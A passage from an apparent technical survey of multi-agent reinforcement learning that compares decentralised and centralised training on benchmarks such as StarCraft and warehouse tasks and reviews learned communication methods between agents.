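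With discounted rewards, the agents can ignore steps beyond a certain point, and the number of episodes becomes quasi-polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ for a fixed discount factor. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove, under a stronger assumption about PPAD, that polynomial time is impossible. Their algorithm is far from practical. For two agents with two actions each, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, it has to plan 51 steps ahead, and the bound on the number of episodes exceeds $10^{400}$. These figures are for the easier version, in which each agent learns the exact long-run reward of each of its own actions after every episode.

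Some classes of games allow stronger guarantees:

- In a zero-sum networked separable game, each agent plays a two-player game with every neighbour on the interaction graph, and all rewards sum to zero. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves convergence of the agents' current policies, not just of their average.
- In strongly monotone games with continuous actions, simultaneous gradient steps pull the agents towards a single equilibrium. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) cites a result by Höfer and Soner that agents in such games converge using only the public state and their own rewards.
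- In an aggregative game, an agent's reward depends only on its own action and an aggregate of the others' actions, such as total traffic on a road. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to these games, but its bound has the same order as the one that Jin and colleagues proved for all Markov games.

The agents' current policies can converge slowly even in one-shot games. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) cites a lower bound of order $t^{-1/4}$ on the error after $t$ rounds when agents observe only their own rewards. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds.

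### Messages that help agents choose an equilibrium

Agents can reach a CCE and still do poorly. In the channel game, it is also a CCE for both devices to transmit with probability 2/3, and both then earn 0. Two recent methods use messages to steer agents towards better equilibria.

In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026), each agent sends one randomised bit per round. The agents use these bits to search for an equilibrium that scores well on a measure of social welfare specified by the designer. The method covers general Markov games with discounted rewards.

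In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) let agents communicate only with their current neighbours on a changing graph. Each agent compares its recent rewards and generates a random signal that it is content or discontent. Neighbours exchange time-stamped tables of these signals, which spread across the network without revealing anyone's actions or rewards. The agents use majority votes over time to recover signals that the changing links have garbled or delayed. Kiremitci and Sayin prove that regret relative to the best equilibrium grows only logarithmically with time, whether welfare is the sum of rewards or a measure that also values fairness. Their theorem covers only one-shot games, which have no changing state for the agents to track.

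## Benchmark experiments comparing decentralised with centralised training

The theorems in the earlier sections don't cover neural networks acting on partial observations, which are the learners most experimenters use. Evidence about these learners comes mainly from benchmark experiments.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure the effect of central training, an experimenter has to keep everything else equal. A larger neural network, more training or better-tuned hyperparameters can each produce a performance gap that looks like the benefit of a coordinator.

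In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately in each environment, then ran the best settings with five random seeds. Algorithms that reuse stored experience got 2 or 4 million time steps, depending on the environment, and those that learn only from fresh experience got ten times as many. Papoudakis and colleagues consider this fair if the simulator is reasonably fast, but it wouldn't be fair for robots, where every step takes real time.

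*MA2QL* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also has to match the number of updates, because its agents take turns to learn. With three agents, each learns only a third of the time, so during its turn it makes three times as many updates per step as an ordinary independent learner.

*Parameter sharing* is a less obvious form of centralisation. All agents use one network, which receives each agent's identity as an extra input and trains on everyone's experience. With ten agents, the network gets ten times as much data as a separate learner would. Each critic may still take only one agent's observations as input, so papers often call such learners independent. But training requires collecting experience or parameters from all the agents, which makes it centralised. Su and colleagues rule out parameter sharing for this reason. Papoudakis and colleagues found that it raised average returns in every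 environment except simple matrix games, with the largest gains where rewards were rare.

### Independent PPO on StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was the main benchmark for several years. Each agent controls one soldier in a battle against the game's built-in opponent and sees only within a fixed radius. Algorithms with centralised training and decentralised execution (CTDE) dominated the benchmark. One of the strongest, QMIX, learns a value for each agent's actions and trains a central network to combine these values into one for the team.

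Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tried something much simpler. They gave each agent a critic that sees only local observations and trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard single-agent method. PPO limits how far a policy moves in one update. If $w$ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and $A$ is the action's estimated advantage, the actor maximises

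$$\min\{\,wA,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\,\}$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With $\epsilon=0.2$, an agent that took a good action half the time gains nothing from raising its probability above 60% in that update.

Independent PPO beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps. It also beat MAPPO, which is the same method with a critic that takes the global state as input. On a map called corridor, where six soldiers hold a narrow passage against 24 attackers, independent PPO won 80% of battles and MAPPO won none.

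Without clipping, the independent learners did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate didn't make up for it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping reduces non-stationarity because each agent's teammates change more slowly. This is plausible but unproven, and clipping limits changes in a team's joint policy less tightly than changes in a single agent's policy. If five agents each raise the probability of an action by 20%, the probability that they take those actions together becomes about 2.5 times as high.

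These scores call for caution because the MAPPO figures came from another group's paper and the settings for independent PPO varied from map to map. The experiment is good evidence that a team can win these battles without a critic with access to the full state. It doesn't show that agents can learn to win them without central training, because the agents shared the parameters of their actors and critics.

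### Twenty-five tasks instead of one game

When Papoudakis and colleagues compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, the advantage of independent PPO mostly disappeared. The table gives median win rates from the 2020 StarCraft study and average returns from the broader comparison. The independent learners shared parameters in all these results.

| Study | Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
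| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | StarCraft, corridor | 80% | 0% |
| | StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 60% | 9% |
| | StarCraft, 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 90% | 80% |
| Papoudakis and colleagues | StarCraft, corridor | 18.0 | 17.1 |
| | StarCraft, 3s5z | 13.4 | 20.4 |
| | StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.4 | 17.8 |
| | Warehouse, tiny, two robots | 20.2 | 21.2 |
| | Warehouse, tiny, four robots | 31.8 | 49.4 |
| | Warehouse, small, four robots | 19.8 | 27.0 |

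On corridor, one method never won in one study, trailing its rival by 80 points in win rate, but in another study their returns were statistically tied. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but results this different must mean that the method's performance depends heavily on implementation and tuning.

In the warehouse tasks, robots fetch shelves, see only the nine squares around them, and get a reward only for a completed delivery. The central critic made almost no difference with two robots, which rarely block each other in the narrow aisles, but it helped a lot with four. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that central information matters most when agents must coordinate closely and can't see what they need.

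The choice of learning method mattered even more. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, QMIX scored 0.3 despite training centrally, while independent PPO scored 31.8. But QMIX trained for only a tenth as many steps, which may explain part of the gap.

None of the nine algorithms solved the hard versions of the penalty game, in which two agents earn 10 per step for coordinating on a risky pair of actions, earn 2 for a safe pair, and are penalised for some mismatches. With penalties of 25 or more, every algorithm ended with a return of about 50 over 25 steps, which is what the safe pair gives, when the best possible return was 250. Neural networks therefore fall into the same trap as the agents in the left-or-right game, with or without central training.

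### Battles that agents can win without looking

StarCraft remained popular, but it turned out to be a poor test of partial observability. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their own identity and the time step. These agents can't react to anything, so they can only learn a schedule, such as "move left at step 3, fire at step 10".

On several maps, the schedules did as well as policies with full observations. They failed completely on only four maps. Soldiers started every battle in the same places with the same equipment, so a memorised sequence often worked. Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's value estimates from the time step alone. On all but one of the maps they tested, the typical error was less than 12% of the average value.

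This doesn't entirely discredit the results for independent PPO, because the three hard maps on which it beat QMIX are among the four on which the schedules failed. But even on those maps, agents saw so far that most of the relevant information was visible to the whole team. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability *meaningful* only if one agent sees something that matters to another's choice and that the other can neither see nor infer. A task without meaningful partial observability lacks the feature that makes Dec-POMDPs so hard.

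SMACv2, the replacement benchmark, randomises starting positions and unit types and gives units more realistic sight ranges. Policies that followed a fixed schedule, ignoring what agents saw, did not perform well on any of its maps. After 10 million training steps, the best algorithms won roughly half their battles against equal forces and very few when their 20 units faced 23. QMIX generally did better than MAPPO. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically, so giving PPO's critic the global state helped little even when agents had to react to what they saw.

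In a harder variant, the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when in range, but its teammates may never see it. When every agent could see the enemies within its range, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some maps. When only the first observer could, they struggled to reach even modest win rates. Ellis and colleagues tested only these two CTDE algorithms, so the experiment shows that hiding information lowers their win rates, but not whether it hurts independent learners more.

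*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms with state-of-the-art results on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) and on a football game can do worse than standard baselines on other fully cooperative tasks, some of which use images as observations.

### Why a central critic may not help

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tested researchers' common assumptions that a central critic makes agents more cooperative and stabilises their training.

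Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s history and $h_j,a_j$ the histories and actions of its teammates. They prove that once both kinds of critic have finished learning, the decentralised critic equals the average of the central one:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}_{h_j,a_j}\big[Q(h_i,h_j,a_i,a_j)\big]$$

The actor acts only on its own history $h_i$, so it has to average over its teammates whether the critic is centralised or decentralised. Both critics therefore give it the same expected gradient. The proof assumes that histories have a fixed length, all actors have the same form, and policies change slowly enough for the critics to keep up.

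Lyu and colleagues prove that a central critic gives the actor a gradient at least as noisy as a decentralised critic does. In one of their paper's examples, two agents make breakfast. Cereal with milk gets a reward of 3, pickles with vodka gets 1, and the other pairs get nothing. If agent 2 picks milk half the time, a decentralised critic always values agent 1's cereal at 1.5, whereas a central critic values it at 3 or 0, depending on what agent 2 just did. The average is the same, but the variance is 2.25 instead of zero.

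The decentralised critic's values can be out of date while it is still learning. If agent 2 starts to choose milk 90% of the time, the correct value of cereal rises to 2.7, but agent 1's critic stays near 1.5 until it has trained on enough new breakfasts. The central critic's values of 3 and 0 remain correct. The decentralised critic's values are therefore more biased, but the central critic makes policy updates noisier.

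Neither a centralised nor a decentralised critic keeps agents from settling on a poor pair of actions. In the climb game, two agents earn 11 if both pick the best action, but the team can lose 30 if only one does. If the teammate acts at random, the best action earns (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.3 on average, while a safer one earns 3.7. A centralised critic quickly learns that the best pair is worth 11, but the actor's feedback for picking the best action still averages −6.3. In 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on a pair worth 5, while a central controller found the pair worth 11.

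Lyu and colleagues then compared the critics on a wide range of tasks, usually with 20 runs per method. Central and decentralised critics performed about equally on many of them, including StarCraft battles and predator-prey games. In Dectiger, agents with a central critic gave up listening for the tiger and opened an agreed door at once, and did worse than agents with decentralised critics. When agents had to catch a target together, the central critic fell further behind the decentralised critics as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 12 by 12.

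These results don't contradict the warehouse scores, because the theorem applies to critics that have finished learning. Critics learn slowly in the warehouse because rewards are so rare, and a less biased critic probably matters more there than a less noisy gradient.

The central critics in the 2021 study take all agents' histories as input. Many implementations, including MAPPO, use the global state instead, and *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this can itself introduce bias. In Dectiger, for example, the state includes the tiger's position but not what the agents have heard, so a critic given only the state can't tell how well informed an agent is.

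### Algorithms designed for agents that exchange nothing

Independent PPO is a single-agent method that also works for teams. Jiang and colleagues describe several algorithms that address non-stationarity directly, without messages or shared parameters. The proofs for these algorithms all assume that each agent can see the global state.

**I2Q** has each agent plan for ideal teammates. An agent can't see its teammates' actions, but it can see which state follows, so it learns a value for each pair of successive states:

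$$Q^{ss}_i(s,s')\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{s''}Q^{ss}_i(s',s'')$$

where $s''$ ranges over the states that can follow $s'$. For each of its own actions, the agent assumes that its teammates will do whatever leads to the best possible next state, and applies Q-learning to that imagined transition. Ideal teammates don't change, so the target holds still. If the environment has no randomness, the agents reach the best joint policy. Otherwise the method can fail, for the same reason as optimistic Q-learning.

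*Best Possible Q-Learning* (2023) extends the guarantee to random environments. For each way its teammates might behave, an agent averages the value over the environment's randomness, then keeps the highest average. This requires separate data for each possible behaviour. The neural-network version stores all its experience together and relies on the teammates' changing policies for variety, so it doesn't exactly meet the theorem's condition.

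In **MA2QL**, the agents take turns learning while the others' policies stay fixed. Su and colleagues prove that the team reaches a Nash equilibrium if each agent learns nearly optimal values in its turn and always has a unique best action. The equilibrium may be a poor one, and the agents need an agreed schedule. In a random game with 30 states, three agents and five actions each, MA2QL converged much faster than independent Q-learning, which took about 2,000 steps. It also consistently beat independent Q-learning on particle, robot-simulation and StarCraft tasks. With neural networks, it reuses experience from earlier turns to save samples, so the guarantee no longer holds.

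**Decentralised policy optimisation** (DPO) lets everyone learn at once but charges each agent for changing its policy. Let $L_i$ be the gain that agent $i$ estimates from its own change, $D_i$ a measure of how far its policy moves, and $N$ the number of agents. The team's improvement is at least

$$\sum_i\Big[\tfrac1N L_i-M\sqrt{D_i}-C\,D_i\Big]$$

where $M$ and $C$ are constants. Each term depends on one agent's policy, so agents can maximise their own terms separately and the team never gets worse. The constants are large, however, so the practical algorithm replaces them with adjustable weights and no longer has the strict guarantee.

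### DNA-MARL: private rewards over a changing network

The averaging algorithms of Zhang and colleagues can handle private rewards, but they need the global state. Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, combine private rewards, partial observations and a communication graph that changes at random. Their algorithm, DNA-MARL, uses messages only between training episodes. In its actor-critic version, the agents repeat these steps:

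1. Each agent plays an episode, acting on its own observations and recording its own rewards.
2. For every time step it computes a target, $y^i_t=r^i_{t+1}+\gamma V(o^i_{t+1})$, from its own reward and its critic's value for its next observation.
3. The agents average these targets with their neighbours over $K$ rounds.
4. Each agent moves its critic towards the averaged targets. Its actor makes an action more likely if the averaged target is higher than the critic expected.
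5. Every few episodes, the agents also average the parameters of their critics and actors.

Step 3 is the new part. Suppose three predators chase a prey, and the one that catches it receives a reward of 10. If we ignore future rewards, their targets at that moment are 10, 0 and 0. With perfect averaging, all three targets become 3.3, so a predator that only blocked the escape route also learns to do so again. Averaging only the critic parameters doesn't have this effect, because each critic still receives a different observation.

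Varela and colleagues compared DNA-MARL with a central critic trained on all agents' observations and the team reward, with a version of Zhang and colleagues' critic averaging, and with independent learners. They used three navigation tasks and three foraging tasks. In the foraging tasks, agents see two squares in each direction and must sometimes work together to pick up a fruit. Each score is the best average return at any of 41 checkpoints, over ten random seeds. Higher scores are better, even when they are negative.

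| Actor-critic method | Foraging, easy | Foraging, medium | Foraging, hard | Adversary | Spread | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central critic | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 17.39 | −92.19 | 26.63 |
| DNA-MARL | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 17.68 | −91.96 | 26.09 |
| Critic averaging | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 16.46 | −93.49 | 19.63 |
| Independent | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 16.30 | −94.39 | 19.10 |

DNA-MARL's score doesn't differ significantly from the central critic's on five of the six tasks. In Tag, the predator task, DNA-MARL closes 93% of the gap between independent and central learning.

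However, the methods differ in more than whether training is centralised. The independent learners maximise their own rewards, while the central learner maximises the team's, so part of the gap comes from different goals rather than missing information. The central learner also shares parameters, which DNA-MARL approximates by averaging its actors, but the other two methods don't. Critic averaging did worse than no communication on all the foraging tasks, perhaps because of its settings. According to the preprint of *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025), it averaged only every tenth episode, over five rounds with one link each. The original algorithm averages at every step.

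Experiments that removed parts of DNA-MARL give cleaner evidence. Averaging targets as well as critics raised the score on hard foraging and, by a larger margin, on Tag. But in a version based on Q-learning, averaging targets didn't help on any task and made foraging results worse, and the gains came from averaging parameters. The result from Varela and colleagues is therefore convincing for one family of learners but doesn't necessarily extend to another.

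Agreement was also easier to reach on this network than it sounds. DNA-MARL used the same five rounds of communication, with one random link active in each round. This cuts the typical disagreement among three agents to about 18% of its starting value, whereas in a group of 100, at most ten agents would have exchanged anything.

### MADDPG with networked critics

MADDPG is a CTDE algorithm for continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate. Its critics take all agents' observations and actions as input during training. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler, 2025), a course project at ETH Zurich, decentralises it with *surrogate policies*. Each agent's actor uses its own observation to predict an action for every member of the team. The agent carries out its own action and uses the others to estimate what its teammates will do next. The critic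 still learns from the true joint actions, so training is not fully decentralised, because each agent has to observe what all the others did.

Agents may invent incompatible plans for one another, so two further versions connect their critics over a network. In the "hard" version, each agent replaces its critic's parameters $\mu_i$ with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. The "soft" version adds a penalty to the critic's training loss:

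$$\zeta\sum_j c_{ij}\,\frac{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}{\|\mu_j\|^2}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the weight of the link and $\zeta$ sets how strongly the critics pull together.

Bolliger and colleagues tested all three versions against the original on a task in which agents spread out to cover landmarks without colliding. They report the scores as curves:

| Agents | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | The original MADDPG reached the best final scores |
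| 4 and 5 | All methods reached about the same score, and the original took longer |
| 10 | The original and the hard version were unstable, the other two stable |

Matching scores for decentralised and centralised training are not very informative in the larger teams. When Bolliger and colleagues watched the agents play, they saw effective policies only in teams of two or three. They also ended the ten-agent run early because of the computation it required.

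The networked versions never beat the one without a network. An obvious reason is that every agent observes the positions of all agents and landmarks and receives the same reward, so messages had almost nothing to add. The links were also extremely weak, with each agent giving its neighbours a combined weight of 0.001. Raising this to 0.05 made the networked versions learn more slowly, and the hard version failed to converge in teams of more than three. DNA-MARL's messages were useful because its agents had private rewards to combine.

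### What the scores leave out

Benchmarks measure typical performance on the chosen tasks and easily miss rare failures. If an algorithm fails in 5% of training runs, an experiment with ten seeds has a 60% chance of producing no failures. Many of the comparisons above used only three or five seeds.

The teams are also small. Most have two to five agents, and even the largest StarCraft team has only 27. DNA-MARL's teams of two to four have hardly any distant agents, so its experiments can't test whether an agent's influence fades over many hops or how slowly a long line of agents reaches agreement.

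The benchmark experiments include only mild message failures, if any. In DNA-MARL, a missing link blocks messages in both directions, both agents know about it, and all agents average synchronously. No messages arrive late or corrupted, and none are lost in only one direction, which is the kind of loss that shifted the team's average in the three-agent example.

Most scores also don't reflect how much training and testing the agents needed. To report the best of 41 checkpoints, someone has to test the whole team at each one and pick the best, which agents without a coordinator can't easily do. DNA-MARL's actor-critic agents trained for 20 million steps on most tasks. A team of robots acting once per second would need about 230 days for that, and collisions during training could damage them.

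## Experiments on what agents send and over which links

In DNA-MARL, agents exchange value targets and network parameters, and only between episodes. In other experiments, agents also exchange messages while they act, and they can send almost anything they hold in memory.

### What can travel along an edge

| Message | Numbers per message | What a neighbour learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Tens to hundreds | Exactly what the sender sees |
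| Action | One or a few | What the sender does and, combined with observations, its policy |
| Reward | One | How well the sender is doing and, over time, its goals |
| Value estimate | One | The sender's prospects, and sometimes its reward |
| Network parameters | Thousands or more | How the sender's critic or policy responds to any input |
| Gradient | As many as the parameters | Traces of the data behind the update |
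| Learned vector | As many as the designer allows | Whatever training made useful to send |

Observations and learned vectors help agents act, so they have to arrive within the time step. Rewards, value estimates, parameters and gradients help agents learn and can usually wait until the end of an episode.

Gradients can reveal an agent's observations as well as its rewards. If a linear critic takes only the agent's own observation as input, the gradient from a single step is a multiple of that observation's features. Averaging gradients over a large batch makes the features of any one observation harder to recover. Learned vectors aren't designed to be private either, since ordinary training doesn't penalise an agent for revealing details.

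Agents sometimes do better when they send less information. In an experiment in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that sent short verbal descriptions did better than agents that sent raw observations, even when an oracle wrote the descriptions and neither group learned language. The raw observations contained more information, but the receivers had to work out which parts mattered.

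### Learned messages and graph neural networks

Two algorithms from 2016 began work on learned messages. In CommNet, by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, each agent receives the average of the other agents' internal vectors. In DIAL, by Foerster and colleagues, the receiver's gradient flows back through the channel, so the sender learns which message would have helped. Both train centrally because backpropagation runs through every agent's network. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026) avoids central training by treating received messages as fixed inputs, so no gradients pass between agents.

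Many later methods use a *graph neural network*, a network that combines the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge (2026), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication*, reduce a dozen of these methods to a common procedure. With attention, one time step goes like this:

1. Each agent $i$ encodes its observation as a vector $x_i^0$.
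2. It sends the vector to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. It gives each vector, including its own, a score $g$ from a small learned network, and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1: $$w_{ij}=\frac{e^{g(x_i^k,\,x_j^k)}}{\sum_l e^{g(x_i^k,\,x_l^k)}}$$
4. It combines the vectors into a new one, $x_i^{k+1}=f\big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j^k\big)$, where $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for $K$ rounds, then chooses an action based on the final vector, often together with its own observation.

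Suppose an agent has two neighbours, one of which sees an enemy. If that neighbour's vector scores 2, and the other neighbour's vector and the agent's own each score 0, the weights are 79%, 11% and 11%.

As with relayed messages, information travels one hop per round, so after $K$ rounds an agent's vector depends on everything within $K$ hops. Information from farther away can't affect its action in that time step, though agents with memory can pass older information on later. Adding layers to the neural network doesn't extend this range unless the agents also exchange messages more times. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that some methods exchange messages once and then run several layers on the result, which saves traffic but brings in nothing from beyond the first hop.

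Even within the distance set by the bound, little of an observation may survive. If agents on a line weight themselves and their two neighbours equally, and we ignore the nonlinear function, an observation from five hops away makes up only 1/243 of the vector after five rounds. Attention can preserve more of it, provided every agent along the way learns to pass it on.

### Estimating the whole team's view

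*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* uses this procedure to replace the central critic. In its algorithm, DG-MAPPO, each agent has its own encoder, attention weights, actor and critic. The actor and critic both take the agent's observation and the final vector, which estimates what the whole team sees. Each agent trains with PPO on its own stored experience. Agents average their attention parameters with their neighbours', and an extra loss term encourages neighbours' final vectors to be similar.

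The experimenters compared DG-MAPPO with MAPPO and two other CTDE algorithms on ten StarCraft maps. It had the highest win rate, or tied for it, on nine. These are five of the harder maps:

| Map | MAT-Dec | MAPPO | HAPPO | DG-MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m vs 6m | 83.1% | 88.2% | 77.5% | 88.7% |
| 25m | 86.9% | 100% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| MMM2 | 91.2% | 81.8% | 88.8% | 98.9% |
| 6h vs 8z | 93.8% | 88.4% | 76.2% | 95.0% |
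| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 85.3% | 84.3% | 82.8% | 91.9% |

Agents trained with DG-MAPPO keep exchanging messages during battles, while agents trained with the other methods act on their own observations alone. DG-MAPPO's lead could therefore come entirely from what its agents know when they act, rather than from how they trained. The experimenters also took the StarCraft baseline results from earlier publications instead of rerunning the baselines. Their tests of message-passing start at one hop, so they don't show how well the same agents would do without messages. Independent PPO won 60% and 90% of battles on the last two maps without any messages, though its agents shared parameters.

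On two maps the experimenters cut the range from 9 units to 4 and varied the number of hops:

| Map | Agents | One hop | Half as many hops as agents | As many hops as agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h vs 8z | 6 | 77.1% | 83.7% | 83.8% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6% | 92.7% | 93.1% |

The extra hops made little difference on MMM2, where the gain was smaller than the spread between runs. This is not very surprising, because each agent still had links to about half the team. In a connected group of ten with five links each, most agents are probably within two or three hops of one another, so the last seven of the ten hops add almost no new information. The extra hops also increase traffic. If each vector has 128 numbers, the width of the hidden layers, the agents send about 6,400 numbers per time step with one hop and 64,000 with ten.

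A simulated running robot is a better test of communication distance because its six joints are separate agents in a fixed, sparse graph, and each exchanges messages only with adjacent joints. Agents learned faster with three hops than with one, and with six they surpassed the CTDE baselines.

Attention helped on the 6h vs 8z map at every number of hops. On MMM2 and another map, a plain average did as well as attention once agents used several hops. The loss term that pulls neighbours' vectors together helped a lot with six hops and only slightly with one.

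Training was decentralised except for the reward, since the simulator gave every agent the same team reward. The experimenters suggest that agents with private rewards could average them over the network, though the benchmark runs didn't need this. The rule for averaging attention parameters would be unsuitable for rewards, because it takes a plain average over an agent and its neighbours, which gives more weight to well-connected agents.

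DG-MAPPO doesn't necessarily need less traffic than a central trainer. The experimenters concede that it needs more if every agent can reach the central trainer directly. If the agents are connected in a line, data have to hop from agent to agent to reach the centre, and the central trainer's traffic grows with the square of the number of agents. DG-MAPPO's traffic on a line also grows with the square if it uses half as many hops as there are agents, and grows in proportion to the number of agents only if the number of hops stays fixed.

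### How small can a message be?

In many designs, an agent's policy uses the same vector that the agent sends to others. Shrinking the message to four numbers then leaves the agent with only four numbers for its own decisions. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. In its architecture, SLIM, the policy keeps a full-size encoding of the agent's own observation, and a second encoder compresses it into a message of $d$ numbers. An agent can also store all past messages, labelled by sender and time, and apply attention to them.

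To compare methods fairly, they give every agent the same bandwidth budget $\beta$:

$$p\times K\times d\le\beta$$

where $p$ is the fraction of the team that an agent sends to and $K$ is the number of rounds. With a budget of 8, an agent can send eight numbers to everyone once, four numbers to everyone twice, or eight numbers to half the team twice.

They trained SLIM and four older methods with four random seeds each. In Predator-Prey, agents with short sight search a grid for a prey that doesn't move. In Traffic Junction, cars that can't see one another cross an intersection. In Navigation, agents must reach separate goals without colliding. With the largest budget, 64, the results were:

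| Task | CommNet | IC3Net | TarMAC | CommFormer | SLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, easy (steps, lower is better) | 5.68 | 6.10 | 6.18 | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Predator-Prey, medium (steps) | 24.78 | 20.14 | 17.86 | 14.06 | 12.57 |
| Traffic Junction, easy (success) | 31.2% | 85.8% | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99.3% |
| Traffic Junction, medium (success) | 77.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| Navigation (reward) | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.64 | did not converge | 0.81 |

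As the message budget fell from 64 to 1, the older methods mostly got worse, while SLIM's performance dropped only a little, mainly at the traffic junction. In Navigation with 20 agents, SLIM earned 0.95 and TarMAC 0.02. Stored messages helped in Predator-Prey, where it is useful to know which squares others have already searched. With a budget of 8, they reduced the number of steps in the medium task from 14.3 to 13.1, but they stopped helping when messages were very small.

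Separating message and policy plausibly accounts for much of SLIM's robustness, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that separation. Three of the four older methods did worse on the easy junction than on the medium one, which suggests that some runs failed for reasons unrelated to bandwidth. The smallest budget was also one number per message. A 32-bit number can in principle distinguish four billion situations, more than enough for a car's position, so the test limits messages less than it seems to.

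The saving would also be smaller in a real network. Canesse and colleagues note that their budget leaves out packet headers, delays and lost packets. Standard internet headers take 28 bytes, so cutting a message from 64 numbers to one shrinks the packet from 284 bytes to 32, about a ninth of its original size rather than a sixty-fourth.

SLIM's training is centralized because its value function takes every agent's encoded observation as input. Every agent also broadcasts to all the others, so the experiments provide little evidence about sparse graphs.

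### Who chooses the links, and what happens when they fail

CommFormer has a dense version and a sparse version. The sparse version learns a fixed graph in which agents send messages to half the team. Canesse and colleagues compared the two with the same communication budget and found that the sparse version's scores were lower and more variable. Having fewer links allowed longer messages, but this didn't make up for failing to reach the right agents. They left the sparse version out of Traffic Junction because cars there meet different cars each time, which a fixed sparse graph can't accommodate.

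Methods that choose new links at every step could avoid this problem, but a central node often chooses them. Six of the twelve methods that Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues review send all messages to a *proxy*, which builds the graph and combines the vectors. Four of the six need the proxy even after training. *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets agents act without a coordinator, but they learn their links and messages together with a critic that sees the global state. In most of the methods without a proxy, agents exchange messages with any agent in range.

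Researchers rarely test what happens when messages get lost. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues list the tested constraints for eleven methods, and only one of these was tested with lost messages, in teams of at most six agents.

How receivers handle missing messages can change how often agents learn to send them. In *Event-Triggered Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication under Limited-bandwidth Constraint* (2020), agents learn to send messages only when they are worth sending. When receivers replaced missing messages with zeros, the agents drifted towards sending all the time, because the zeros erased the information receivers already had. Having receivers keep the last message from each sender solved this.

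Two recent methods train agents for poor links, but both use a central critic. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) models a narrow channel by delivering only the first few numbers of each message. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026), groups of robots learn to predict messages that don't arrive. The trainer corrects the predictions using the true messages, including the lost ones. Agents that learn over the faulty network itself would have to wait for a late copy of each lost message to make the same correction.

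### When the graph changes after training

*Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a trained policy that uses a graph neural network, which can process a graph of any size, also works on a new graph. In the task, agents must move into a formation, but they see only one target position and must infer the others from the graph.

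| Training | Solved with 3 agents | Solved with 5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 agents only | 100% | 0% |
| 5 agents only | 1.6% | 100% |
| 3 agents, then 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 agents, then 3 | 100% | 0% |

The policies failed on the new graph, and training on it erased what they had learned on the old one. Marzi and colleagues reduce this forgetting by splitting the policy into a graph encoder and a module that picks actions. They freeze the encoder after the first task and train only the action module on later ones, using standard methods against forgetting. After training on six graphs in sequence, agents solved 69% of episodes across all tasks, compared with 38% when the frozen encoder was random. But some versions had more trouble learning the later graphs if the first task had only three agents.

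These failures come partly from the task, because the graph defines the formation and changing it also changes the goal. Performance may drop much less when a radio network loses a link but its agents keep the same job. The StarCraft graphs in the DG-MAPPO experiments change constantly, but they also change during training, so the agents have practice with such changes. Marzi and colleagues train centrally, with one shared policy and a critic that averages all agents' vectors.

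### Do agents use the messages at all?

When Marzi and colleagues removed message exchange from the policy, success fell from 100% to 53% with three agents and from nearly 100% to zero with seven. In their task, removing messages also hides the graph, and therefore the goal, from the agents. In other tasks, agents may send informative messages that other agents don't use.

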